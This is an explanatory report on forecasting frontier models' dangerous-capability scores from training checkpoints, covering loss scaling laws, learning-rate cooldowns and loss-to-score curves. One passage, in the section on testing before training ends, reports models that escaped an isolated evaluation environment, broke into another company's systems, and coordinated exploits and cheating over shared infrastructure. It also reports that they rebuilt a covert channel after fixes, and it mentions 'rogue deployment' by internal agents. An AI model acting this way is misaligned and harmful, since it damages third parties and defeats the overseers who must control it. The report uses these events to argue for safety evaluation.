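# Extrapolating dangerous capability scores from training checkpoints to the final model

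## What is being projected, and why not wait for the finished model?

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, test them for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Some of this testing happens during training. The developer tests a saved copy of the unfinished model and must then project from its score how capable the model will be once training ends and people begin to use it. The methods for doing this mostly come from engineers who wanted to predict the result of an expensive training run before paying for all of it. Researchers have checked most of these methods on ordinary benchmarks, which are standard tests of mathematics, coding or general knowledge. There is much less evidence about how well they work for dangerous capabilities.

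### How a large model is made

A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which are set mainly during pretraining. The network takes in a passage of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and this repeats over trillions of tokens. The pretraining loss is the average error on text that the developer has kept out of the training data.

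The learning rate determines how far the weights move at each step. Developers raise it quickly at the start of training, then lower it to a small fraction of its peak before the end, a phase called learning-rate decay. DeepSeek trained the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens, holding the learning rate at its peak for most of the run and cutting it tenfold near the end. Smaller steps let the weights settle, and the loss usually falls faster during the decay, so a checkpoint saved just before the decay can make the run look worse than it is.

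*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete training run for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The 32-billion-parameter model was first trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and similar material. Next came a "midtraining" stage with more mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and then a stage with long documents, which let the model handle more text at once. Post-training then turned this base model into a usable system through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, for instance those that pass an automatic check. The whole sequence took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, including about nine days of post-training. After the first release, the team continued its best reinforcement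 learning run for another 21 days and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

Throughout training, developers save the weights at intervals, partly so that they can resume after a crash. Each saved copy is a checkpoint. A tester can load it and question it like a finished model, though a checkpoint from pretraining only continues text and has had little or no training in following instructions or using tools. The final model is the model at the end of all planned training, including post-training, in the form that the developer will use or release. The training plan can change, as the Olmo case illustrates.

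### What the tests measure

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early statement of the field's programme, distinguishes two kinds of test. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that would enable severe harm, such as developing cyberattacks or helping to acquire weapons. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model is inclined to use such abilities harmfully. Projection from checkpoints mainly concerns capability.

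A dangerous capability evaluation typically produces a number, such as the share of hacking exercises a model solves or its accuracy on questions about laboratory work. A capability threshold, by contrast, is the level of dangerous capability at which a developer's safety framework, its published policy on severe risks, requires stronger safeguards. Developers usually define that level by what people could do with the model. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, gives the example of significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. No developer can test that directly, so evaluators compare the model with earlier models already judged safe, check whether it removes a bottleneck that experts think holds attackers back, or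 simulate a large part of an attack with human participants. Experts then interpret the results.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes two biology studies that show how far a score can be from the judgement. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, AI made no significant difference to whether people completed a multistage procedure. The null result may not hold for newer models, but even a perfect forecast of the protocol-writing score would not have shown whether a novice could do the physical work. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that nobody can yet reliably predict how gains on particular benchmarks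 translate into real-world capabilities.

Forecasters therefore have to predict the future score roughly correctly and then work out what it would mean. Some developers allow for mistakes by setting an alert threshold, a test result below the capability threshold that triggers fuller assessment or preparation. The gap between the two thresholds is the safety buffer.

### Why developers test before training ends

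One reason not to wait is that testing takes time. Automated comparisons with earlier models take days, according to the Frontier Model Forum. For a model near a threshold, a bottleneck assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after the testers receive the model, and longer if the findings call for more experts or a full simulation. That is long compared with Olmo 3's nine days of post-training, though the comparison is rough because frontier companies work at a different scale. Stronger security, access controls and monitoring also take time to prepare. A developer who discovers only from the finished model that they are needed has to either delay or go ahead without them.

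Early results also leave the developer more options. Shevlane and colleagues recommended evaluating a model at regular intervals during training, and delaying or pausing the run if the results were worrying enough. The developer could then investigate why the capability had appeared, change the data or the training method, or settle for a smaller model. Another reason Shevlane and colleagues gave for testing during training is that tests of a model that has been fine-tuned for safety may reveal little about the base model.

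A model can also be dangerous before it is released. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, argues that crash tests suit cars because a car mainly endangers the people who use it, whereas merely possessing a powerful model can endanger the public. Thieves may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model, and the model itself may pursue unintended goals, possibly even during training. Withdrawing a model from sale doesn't remove the risk of theft as long as the weights exist. METR asked for dangerous capability tests before widespread internal use at the latest, in addition to the usual tests before release.

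The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a narrower position. It accepts that autonomous or deceptive capabilities, and those valuable to sophisticated adversaries, can pose risks before deployment. But it holds that misuse by people with few resources mostly requires a widely available model, so developers can deal with it closer to release. This distinction seems reasonable for low-skill misuse, but it does not reduce the risk from theft or from the model's own actions.

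Events in 2026 have made the risk from the model's own actions much less hypothetical. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that agents (models acting through software tools) used inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models still in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat weeks before the attack, when they were given tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI fixed the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training,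 but within days agents had rebuilt the communication channel that they later used in the attack.

Early testing is still difficult. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning, and that testing during training poses technical problems that still need research.

### From a checkpoint's score to the final model's capability

Four things separate a checkpoint's score from what the final model will eventually be able to do. The checkpoint still has to go through the rest of pretraining, and then post-training. It may already have abilities that the test failed to bring out. And after release, people find better tools and methods for using the model. A developer who extends the curve of successive checkpoint scores is estimating mostly the effect of the remaining pretraining. The developer also can't simply add four separate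 estimates, because post-training may supply the skill whose absence held down the checkpoint's score.

Even for the rest of pretraining, the curve is reliable only while the training recipe stays the same. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested nine checkpoints of a model with five pretraining stages on SWE-bench Verified, an ordinary benchmark of 500 software repair tasks. Over the last third of stage two, which included learning-rate decay, the model's success rate rose by only 0.73 percentage points, to 10.15%. Stage three added records of agents at work and longer texts, and the rate rose to 27.30%. After the last two stages, it was 30.65%. A forecast that extended the line from stage two would have missed most of the rise. The experiment can't separate the effect of the agent records from that of the longer texts, because both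 were added in the same stage, but either way a forecaster needs to know what the later stages contain.

Changes of recipe also complicate the horizontal axis of such a curve, which usually shows training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. Effective compute adjusts this figure for better algorithms. Suppose a new method reaches a given level of performance with a third of the compute that the old method needed. A developer who uses the new method and also spends twice as much compute has increased effective compute by 2 × 3 = 6 times. In general,

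effective compute = actual compute × efficiency gain over the reference method.

The Frontier Model Forum lists "compute multipliers" among the signs that a planned run may bring a jump in capability. But the measured efficiency gain depends on the benchmark used. Over the last third of stage three, the model that Qin and colleagues followed gained 4.35 points on software repair but only 0.09 points on an aggregate of conventional benchmarks. A multiplier calculated from the conventional benchmarks would hardly have reflected the gain in software repair.

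A curve through pretraining checkpoints doesn't capture the effect of post-training, because none of those checkpoints has undergone it. Qin and colleagues also compared two base models with their post-trained versions on the same benchmark. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rose from 34.23% to 49.40%, and MiMo-V2.5 from 37.70% to 74.00%, so the gap between the two models grew from less than four points to almost 25. The base and post-trained models were tested with different software set-ups, so the figures do not isolate the effect of post-training, but they give little reason to expect that a base model's score will predict the final one.

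A partial remedy is to give every checkpoint the same short course of fine-tuning before the test. A curve through the resulting scores reflects a small, fixed amount of post-training but does not show what the full programme will add. *ZGCM-1* (2026) took this approach with an open model, again using ordinary benchmarks, but gave the last checkpoint three passes through the fine-tuning data and the others two. Scores on individual benchmarks did not rise at every checkpoint.

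A test can understate a model's abilities if elicitation is weak. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and other effort that testers use to get the most from a model, and small choices in it can have very large effects. On a sample of 100 tasks, Qin and colleagues changed only the text format in which the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had to write its reasoning and commands, and its success rate rose from 4.33% to 33.00%. If a developer had tested every checkpoint with the worse format, every score would have been too low, but the curve could still have looked regular, and only better elicitation would have exposed the error. The size of the shortfall can also change during training. In the team's own model, the share of valid tool commands rose from 79.78% to 97.06% between the end of stage one and the end of stage two, so its score may have grown partly because it got better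 at using the test's interface, not at repairing software.

Gains after release are the hardest to project because they depend on methods nobody has invented yet or tools the developer did not test. Shevlane and colleagues pointed to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance. In hindsight that was also a failure of elicitation, but no tester could have corrected it without knowing the technique. With models that reason at length before answering, users can also often improve the results by paying for more computation per question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes this point and gives one company's framework only 25% for explaining how its assessments account for later enhancements. Checkpoint scores contain no information about such gains,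 so a developer can only allow for them based on how much earlier models improved after release.

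## How is the final training loss predicted from a partly finished run?

The rest of pretraining is the easiest part to project, because the loss usually falls along a smooth curve that a short formula can describe. Changes in the training data complicate the estimate, as does the learning rate, which distorts the loss of an unfinished model. The studies behind these methods measured loss and, in a few cases, scores on ordinary benchmarks, but not dangerous capabilities. Converting a loss into a test score is a separate problem.

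### The loss scaling law

A scaling law for loss is a fitted formula that relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of training data. Most researchers start from a form that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022, often known as the Chinchilla law after the model they designed with it:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss at the end of a training run, N is the number of parameters (roughly, the number of weights) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss due to limited data. To find the five constants E, A, a, B and b, researchers train a set of models and choose the values that best fit the measured losses. OpenAI and others have used this approach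 to forecast the loss of large models from smaller ones.

Once a run is under way, N no longer changes, so the first two terms add up to a single constant, K:

L = K + B/D^b, where K = E + A/N^a

Suppose the loss in an invented run follows L = 1.70 + 0.30 × D^(−0.30), where D is the number of training tokens in trillions. The loss is about 1.885 at 5 trillion tokens, 1.850 at 10 trillion and 1.822 at 20 trillion. Each doubling of the data removes about 19% of the remaining loss above 1.70, so the gains shrink, and a model of this size can't get below 1.70 with any amount of data.

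With only the first two of those losses, a forecaster could not tell whether K was 1.65, 1.70 or 1.75, because for each value some B and b would fit both points exactly. The forecasts from 1.65 and 1.75 differ by only about 0.004 for a run that ends at 20 trillion tokens, but by about 0.02 at 100 trillion. Projecting a half-finished run to its end is therefore much safer than projecting across several orders of magnitude. The loss may also stop following the smooth curve. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) gives a theoretical reason, which is that an apparent power law can come from a finite range of slowly learned components and ends once training has exhausted them.

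### Why a checkpoint is not a smaller finished model

The formula describes completed runs, in which the learning rate has already decayed. A checkpoint from the middle of a run usually still has a high learning rate, so a checkpoint at 10 trillion tokens can't be treated as a finished model with D = 10. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, compare training to a descent down a slide, with the weights swinging from side to side until the decay reduces the swinging. The loss drops as a result, so a checkpoint taken before the decay has a higher loss than a completed run on the same amount of data.

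Suppose every checkpoint before the decay in the invented run has a loss 0.045 higher than a finished model trained on the same number of tokens.

| Training tokens (trillions) | Finished model | Before the decay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.885 | 1.930 |
| 10 | 1.850 | 1.895 |
| 20 | 1.822 | 1.867 |

A forecaster who extended the right-hand column from the first half of the run would predict a final loss of 1.867, but the final model will reach 1.822. This error of 0.045 is larger than the actual drop in loss from the second 10 trillion tokens, 0.028. It is also in the unsafe direction, because overestimating loss generally means underestimating capability.

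The cosine schedule, once the most common learning-rate schedule, makes the final loss harder to predict. It lowers the rate gradually over the whole run, typically to 10% of its peak, so each checkpoint has had a different amount of decay and no single correction suits them all. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues, 2024) confirmed an earlier finding that a cosine schedule gives the best loss only at the training length it was planned for. Earlier checkpoints have a higher loss than the model could have reached with the same data. Extending the curve past the planned length doesn't reliably predict the loss of a longer run either, because the late improvement came from the falling rate, which is by then too low for much further progress.

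### Cooldown branches

The alternative that Hägele and colleagues tested holds the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only in a short final phase, the cooldown. DeepSeek-V4's schedule was of roughly this kind. Because the cooldown can begin from any saved checkpoint, a developer can measure what the model would be like if training ended early:

1. Save a checkpoint, and let the main run continue at its constant learning rate.
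2. Train a copy of the checkpoint a little further while lowering the rate as planned for the end of the real run.
3. Measure the copy's loss on the same held-out text as before. D includes the tokens used in the cooldown.
4. Do the same from several other checkpoints, fit K, B and b to the results, and calculate the loss at the planned end.

To get a loss value for 10 trillion tokens with a cooldown over the last fifth, the developer would branch off at 8 trillion. In the invented run, branches ending at 2.5, 5 and 10 trillion tokens would together need 3.5 trillion extra tokens, or 17.5% of the whole run. If a cooldown of 5% were enough, they would need less than 0.9 trillion. Three branches are the minimum needed to fit the curve's three unknown constants, but the fitted curve would pass through all three points even if it were wrong.

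Cooldowns of this length worked in small experiments. Hägele and colleagues found that, for a 210-million-parameter model, a constant learning rate with a 20% cooldown almost perfectly matched a well-tuned cosine schedule. Longer cooldowns added little improvement. In a run of 200,000 steps, or about 20 billion tokens, a cooldown of only 10,000 steps almost matched the cosine schedule. A one-billion-parameter model had nearly the same average score on ordinary benchmarks with either schedule, 46.26 with cosine and 46.23 with the team's preferred cooldown. Some benchmark scores jumped when the cooldown began and the loss dropped, but others did not. A cooled branch is therefore probably a better stand-in for the finished base model in a capability test than the raw checkpoint is. However, the largest model in the study had eight billion parameters, and its run was short.

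A branch is informative only if it imitates the decay that the developer will use. In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues found that the shape of the cooldown changes the resulting model. The final learning rate also matters, and it can affect loss and benchmark scores differently. When Hägele and colleagues decayed the learning rate to zero on a cosine schedule, instead of to 10% of its peak, the loss improved but the benchmark average fell from 46.26 to 45.88.

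Instead of running a cooldown, a developer can average the weights of several recent checkpoints, which cancels some of the swinging without further training. *WSM* (2025) gives a method for converting a planned decay into an approximately equivalent average. Results differ on how much of the cooldown's effect averaging recovers. Averaging improved the 210-million-parameter model that Hägele and colleagues trained at a constant rate, but its loss remained above that of a properly cooled model. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), however, two copies of a model were trained for another 250 billion tokens, one at a constant rate and one with a decaying rate, and merged checkpoints from the first matched the second. The two studies used different models and averaging methods, so a developer who wants to rely on averages should run at least one real cooldown for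 comparison.

### Laws that include the learning rate

Instead of removing the effect of the learning rate by experiment, a forecaster can put it in the formula. Tissue and colleagues trained a model with 594 million parameters for 20,000 steps, once at a constant rate and once with a cosine schedule, and fitted a single equation to every point of the two loss curves:

L = 2.628 + 0.429 × S1^(−0.550) − 0.411 × S2

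S1 is the sum of the learning rates at all steps so far, a rough measure of how far the weights have moved. S2 measures the decay of the learning rate. At each step, a quantity m becomes 0.999 times its previous value plus the amount by which the learning rate has just fallen, and S2 is the sum of m over all steps. The factor 0.999 spreads the benefit of each reduction over the following steps, because the team noticed that the loss responds to changes in the rate with a delay. While the rate is constant, S2 is zero and the equation has the same form as K + B/D^b.

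According to the equation, even a short decay in the learning rate can lower the final loss noticeably. Suppose a run lasts 60,000 steps at the team's peak rate of 0.0002, with the rate falling linearly to zero over the last 6,000. The equation gives a loss of 2.744 just before the decay and 2.672 at the end. If the rate stayed constant, the final loss would be 2.737, so extending the constant-rate curve would overestimate the final loss by 0.065.

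Tissue and colleagues used the equation to predict the loss curves of 60,000-step runs under schedules that were not used in the fit. The mean error was about 0.2%, or roughly 0.005 at this level of loss. They also report good predictions for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, a run ten times as long as the one used for the fit. The equation also matches the published curve of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, but they fitted it to the completed curve, so this match is weaker evidence that it can forecast.

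The developer still has to run a cooldown somewhere to use the equation. S2 stays at zero while the learning rate in the main run is constant, so checkpoints from that period can't be used to estimate the coefficient in front of S2. The coefficient has to come from a cooldown branch or from a smaller model. Tissue and colleagues found that the drop in loss during the decay is greater for larger models, so they add another fitted exponent to correct a coefficient taken from a smaller model.

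Later work refines the same idea. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) gives a formula that predicts whole loss curves under new schedules from fewer than three training curves, whereas the conventional method needs more than ten full runs to predict the final loss under one schedule. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that a law fitted under some methods of controlling the size of the weights carried over to another method once the researchers replaced the nominal learning rate with an effective one. *ArchSpace* (2026) keeps the Chinchilla form but adds an exponent that couples model size and data, along with terms for the extra loss from a suboptimal learning rate or batch size (the amount of data per step).

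Smaller models can also help more directly. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divided each loss in a run by the run's final loss and plotted the result against the fraction of training completed. Under the right conditions, the curves of small and large models coincided. Suppose the small models' loss was 4% above its final value at the halfway point. If the invented run has a loss of 1.895 after 10 of its 20 trillion tokens, its forecast final loss is 1.895 / 1.04 = 1.822. This ratio already accounts for the decay because the small models have been through it.

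The curves roughly coincide only if the models have the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of training tokens per parameter, and the same optimizer timescale (the share of the run over which the training algorithm averages its updates). When Bergsma and colleagues met these conditions, the curves roughly coincided for models from 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, a thousandfold range in compute. The curves did not coincide for Meta's Llama 2 models, which differed in tokens per parameter and timescale. A departure from the common curve can also reveal a fault, as in one run with 1.8 billion parameters, where it exposed a numerical problem well before the ordinary loss curve turned upwards. A forecaster would not want to extrapolate from checkpoints affected by such a problem.

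### What intermediate checkpoints add

Researchers have traditionally fitted scaling laws only to the final losses of completed runs, because an undecayed checkpoint's loss is too high. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) tested whether this was good practice. They collected losses from 485 published models in more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. For each family, they set aside the largest models, fitted the Chinchilla form to the others and compared its predictions with the measured losses of the models they had set aside.

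Including the intermediate checkpoints substantially improved the predictions, even though the formula did not include the learning rate. Choshen and colleagues also extrapolated from partly trained versions of the target model, and concluded that its final loss can generally be predicted from about a third of the way through training. For the invented run, that would be after six or seven trillion tokens.

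Including the earliest checkpoints makes the prediction less accurate, because the loss is erratic at the start of training. For some families, including OPT and Pythia, leaving out the first 10 billion tokens reduced the error from over 15% to between 4% and 10%. The paper also states the rule as discarding roughly the first 10% of checkpoints. The two rules agree for a run of 100 billion tokens, but in a run of 20 trillion, the token rule would remove 0.05% of the training and the percentage rule 10%. A developer at that scale would have to check how the fit changes after leaving out more of the early checkpoints.

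Random seeds limit how accurate a prediction can be. A seed is the number that determines a model's random starting weights and other chance elements of training, and changing only the seed can shift the loss by up to 4%. That is also about the best error that Choshen and colleagues typically obtained. They recommend fitting the scaling law to at least five models, which can be small, because one model with an unusual loss can make the law inaccurate. Accuracy also depends on how far the prediction extrapolates. Using constants for model size from other families, they predicted the loss of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model to within 1% from the checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter one, but their forecasts for OPT's 175-billion-parameter model were off by 15% to 37%.

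In the invented run, 4% of the final loss is 0.073, more than the improvement between 5 and 20 trillion tokens. A law based on other models may therefore be useful for choosing a design but too imprecise to predict how much a particular run will still improve. Checkpoints from the run itself avoid much of this problem because they share one seed, and the constant K absorbs most of the seed's effect. That probably explains much of the difference between the 4% here and the 0.2% that Tissue and colleagues achieved with a single model size and set-up.

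The success of undecayed checkpoints is also less surprising because the missing decay in the 60,000-step example was worth about 2.4% of the loss, which is within the error that Choshen and colleagues accept. A safety team that needs a finer forecast can't ignore the missing decay. The team would also want to know the direction of the errors, but the study's measure doesn't distinguish forecasts that are too high from those that are too low.

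### How fitting choices change the answer

Two competent people can fit different scaling laws to the same losses. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Of these, 45 stated a quantified law, but only 28 described how they had fitted the curve and 19 supplied their analysis code. Most of the papers used models with fewer than a billion parameters, and most did not report any meaningful check of their fitted law. Li and colleagues then fitted laws to three collections of training runs, including their own, varying one decision at a time.

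Every decision tested affected the results. Using a single learning rate for models of all sizes, instead of finding the best one for each, changed the results dramatically. Leaving out the largest models also caused a major shift. In one collection, the choice of whether to count the parameters that represent the vocabulary did too.

The algorithm that fits the constants can also miss the best fit. It starts from a guess and improves it step by step, and it may stop at a solution that is only better than those nearby. On data reconstructed from the original Chinchilla paper, a search that started at the published constants ended almost exactly there, but a search from 4,500 different starting points found other constants that fit more closely. A search that starts only from the expected answer may therefore return that answer even when a better fit exists.

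Li and colleagues are less enthusiastic than Choshen and colleagues about using intermediate checkpoints. They found that including them sometimes made the fit more stable, but the effect was unreliable and depended on the other choices. But the two groups judged success differently. Choshen and colleagues measured how well they predicted the loss of a larger model, while Li and colleagues mainly compared fitted laws and the model sizes those laws would recommend for a given amount of compute. Recommended sizes can change a great deal while the predicted loss changes little, so Li and colleagues' results probably overstate the risk of error for someone who only wants to extend one run to its end.

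When data are scarce, the predicted final loss can still depend on how the curve is fitted. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that the form of a law relating loss to compute varies with the range of compute and the learning curves used in the fit. A developer can at least repeat the fit with different starting values and different cut-offs for early checkpoints, leaving out the latest cooled checkpoint to test which fits predict it. If the fits that pass this test give different final losses, the forecast should include the full range.

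### When the data change partway through

All of these formulas assume that the mixture of training data stays the same, but in practice it often changes. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a run with 20 trillion tokens chosen for breadth and diversity, then 5 trillion that emphasized quality and benchmark accuracy. Bergsma and colleagues observe that most developers now add data related to benchmarks, or special mathematics, code or instruction data, late in training.

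A new mixture can change the constants of the law, including the exponent, as Li and colleagues note from earlier studies. If the developer of the invented run switches to more code at 15 trillion tokens, the forecast of 1.822 applies only to a run that kept the old mixture. After the switch, the loss may end up lower than the old curve predicted on held-out code and higher on ordinary web text. A single average would hide both changes, so the forecaster needs a separate curve for each kind of text and has to start a new fit after the switch. The new fit has few points at first, and if the learning rate falls during the same phase, the forecaster can't tell from the main run how much of the drop in loss each change caused.

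Cooldown branches also help when the data mixture changes late in training. Hägele and colleagues point out that developers can change the data during a cooldown, and that the Llama 3 team did so to assess the quality of particular data. A branch with the planned late-stage mixture would give an early measure of the combined effect of the new data and the decay, and comparing it with a branch on the old mixture would separate the two. But a branch of half a trillion tokens would show only the beginning of the effect of training on 5 trillion. To estimate the rest, the developer would have to run branches of several lengths or train a smaller model through both phases.

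Tissue and colleagues defend leaving the data out of their formula by arguing that, when pretraining resumes, raising the learning rate again changes the loss much more than the shift in data does. That may be adequate for predicting average loss, but it is a weaker basis for forecasting capabilities. The model that Qin and colleagues followed improved far more at software repair in the stage that introduced new data than during the learning-rate decay before it.

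## How is a test score predicted from loss or compute?

A developer who has forecast the final loss still needs a second step to predict how many biology questions or hacking exercises the finished model will get right. The usual method therefore predicts the loss from compute or data, then predicts the test score from the loss. Some newer methods skip the loss and extrapolate the scores directly. Researchers have tested both approaches almost entirely on ordinary benchmarks.

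### From loss to score

A score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a straight line is no use over a long range. When researchers plot the scores of successive models against falling loss, the points often trace an S. The curve is almost flat while the models fail nearly everything, steep in the middle, and flat again near the top. The logistic function has this shape. Suppose that, in the invented run, the score on some test follows

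score = 1/(1 + exp((L − 1.80)/0.02))

where L is the loss. At a loss of 1.80 the score is 50%. The 0.02 sets the width of the steep part: the score is 27% when the loss is 0.02 above the midpoint and 73% when it is 0.02 below. The finished-model losses from the invented run then give these scores, calculated before rounding the losses:

| Training tokens (trillions) | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
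| 5 | 1.885 | 1% |
| 10 | 1.850 | 7% |
| 20 | 1.822 | 25% |

Going from 5 to 10 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.035 and raises the score by about 6 points. Going from 10 to 20 trillion lowers the loss by 0.028 and raises the score by more than 17 points. Another doubling, to 40 trillion, would lower the loss by 0.023 and bring the score to about 51%. The score rises more with each doubling, even though the loss falls less, because the model is moving up the steep part of the S-shaped curve. A flattening loss curve is therefore not evidence that a dangerous capability is levelling off.

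The same steepness magnifies errors in the loss forecast. Around a score of 25%, a 0.001 change in loss changes the score by almost a full percentage point. An error of 0.005, about the average that Tissue and colleagues achieved in their 60,000-step runs, would move a forecast of 25% to about 20% or 30%. A forecaster who ignored the learning-rate decay and predicted a final loss of 1.867 would expect a score of 3%. The 4% error that Choshen and colleagues typically obtained would make the forecast useless here, since losses 4% above and below 1.822 correspond to scores of about 1% and 93%.

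### Fitting the S-curve

In practice the developer has to estimate the curve as well as the loss. The usual form has four constants:

score = b + a/(1 + exp((L − L₀)/w))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the distance from b to the highest attainable score, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, and w is the width. The data can come from the run's own checkpoints, preferably after a cooldown, or from earlier models.

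The run's own checkpoints share the final model's architecture and most of its training data, but they may cover only the bottom of the S-curve. Halfway through the invented run, the developer would know only the scores of about 1% and 7%. Suppose half the test's questions have a faulty answer key or need some skill that the model will never acquire, so the highest attainable score is 50%. An S-curve with that ceiling can also pass exactly through both early scores. It predicts 22% instead of 25% at 20 trillion tokens, a tolerable difference, but 36% instead of 51% at 40 trillion.

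Low scores are also noisy, so a curve fitted to one or two successes is unreliable. If a checkpoint has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems, it has a 37% chance of solving none of them.

Earlier models can supply the upper part of the curve if they follow the same curve. A model trained on a different mixture of data may know more or less about the test's subject at the same average loss. In the invented run, if the curve's true midpoint were 1.81 rather than 1.80, the final score would be 35% instead of 25%, even with a perfect loss forecast. Losses per token also aren't directly comparable between models that divide text into tokens differently. For these reasons, forecasters often replace the general pretraining loss with the loss on the test's correct answers, which is closer to what the test measures.

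Even this narrower loss can mislead on multiple-choice tests, because it depends only on the probability the model gives the right answer, while the score depends on whether any wrong answer gets a higher probability. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.40. It answers correctly if the other three options get 0.20 each, but wrongly if one of them gets 0.45, even though the loss is the same in both cases. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies the probability on incorrect choices as the reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. A forecaster can reduce the problem by also tracking the probabilities of the wrong options.

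### The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

Two companies have published forecasts for very large models, both now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a prediction of GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, an ordinary benchmark of short Python programming problems. OpenAI registered the prediction before GPT-4 had finished training, using results from models trained with no more than a thousandth of its compute. It fitted a power law relating compute directly to the average logarithm of the pass rate, without first predicting the loss.

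OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The method only works with pass rates above zero, because zero has no logarithm, and very low rates take a great many attempts to measure. The predictions were accurate for most groups. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

Registering the prediction in advance makes it stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. But omitting the hardest problems seriously limits the method's use to a safety team. Dangerous capability tests often consist of tasks that earlier models can't do at all, and the method has nothing to extrapolate from on those tasks.

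Meta used a two-step forecast for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. Its researchers first trained small models with compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations, and related compute to the loss on a benchmark's correct answers. They then fitted an S-curve from that loss to accuracy, adding the older Llama 2 models because these had used more compute and so covered a higher part of the curve. Meta's published example is ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, on which the forecast slightly underestimated the final model's accuracy.

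The 405-billion-parameter model used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 3,800 times as many as the largest of the small models, which Meta rounds up to four orders of magnitude. Only the loss forecast had to extrapolate that far, because the Llama 2 models were used to fit the S-curve. The forecast score was slightly too low, which is the unsafe direction when predicting a dangerous capability. Success on one benchmark also doesn't show how often such forecasts succeed.

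Tests on a small model can greatly overestimate how much a large model will gain from data added late in training. In another of its experiments, Meta added the training problems from two mathematics benchmarks to the last phase of pretraining. An eight-billion-parameter model's score rose by 24.0% on one benchmark and 6.4% on the other, but the largest model's gains were negligible.

### Predicting the score straight from compute

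Apple researchers have since revived the direct approach. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including science questions, school mathematics and coding. For models with the same number of training tokens per parameter, they propose

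−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. As compute grows, the right-hand side approaches zero and accuracy approaches 100%. The curve of Q against compute can still have an S shape, since it is the logarithm of the score that follows a power law.

Multiple-choice tests need a correction for guessing. Krajewski and colleagues estimated the chance score of each test from ten very small models and rescaled the results:

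Q′ = (score − chance)/(1 − chance)

Scores are rescaled so that chance becomes 0% and a perfect score stays at 100%. On a four-option test, where chance is 25%, a raw score of 40% becomes 20%. The law was also fitted without results less than five points above chance, because these varied too much.

The direct law was fitted to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 operations, then used to predict the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.5 percentage points. Two-step forecasts from the same data were off by 4.4 points when they used a straight line from loss to score, and by 4.7 when they used an S-curve. A separate breakdown by benchmark gives the direct law an average error of 2.0 points, still less than half that of the two-step forecasts. Errors ranged from 0.5 points on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a test of school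 mathematics.

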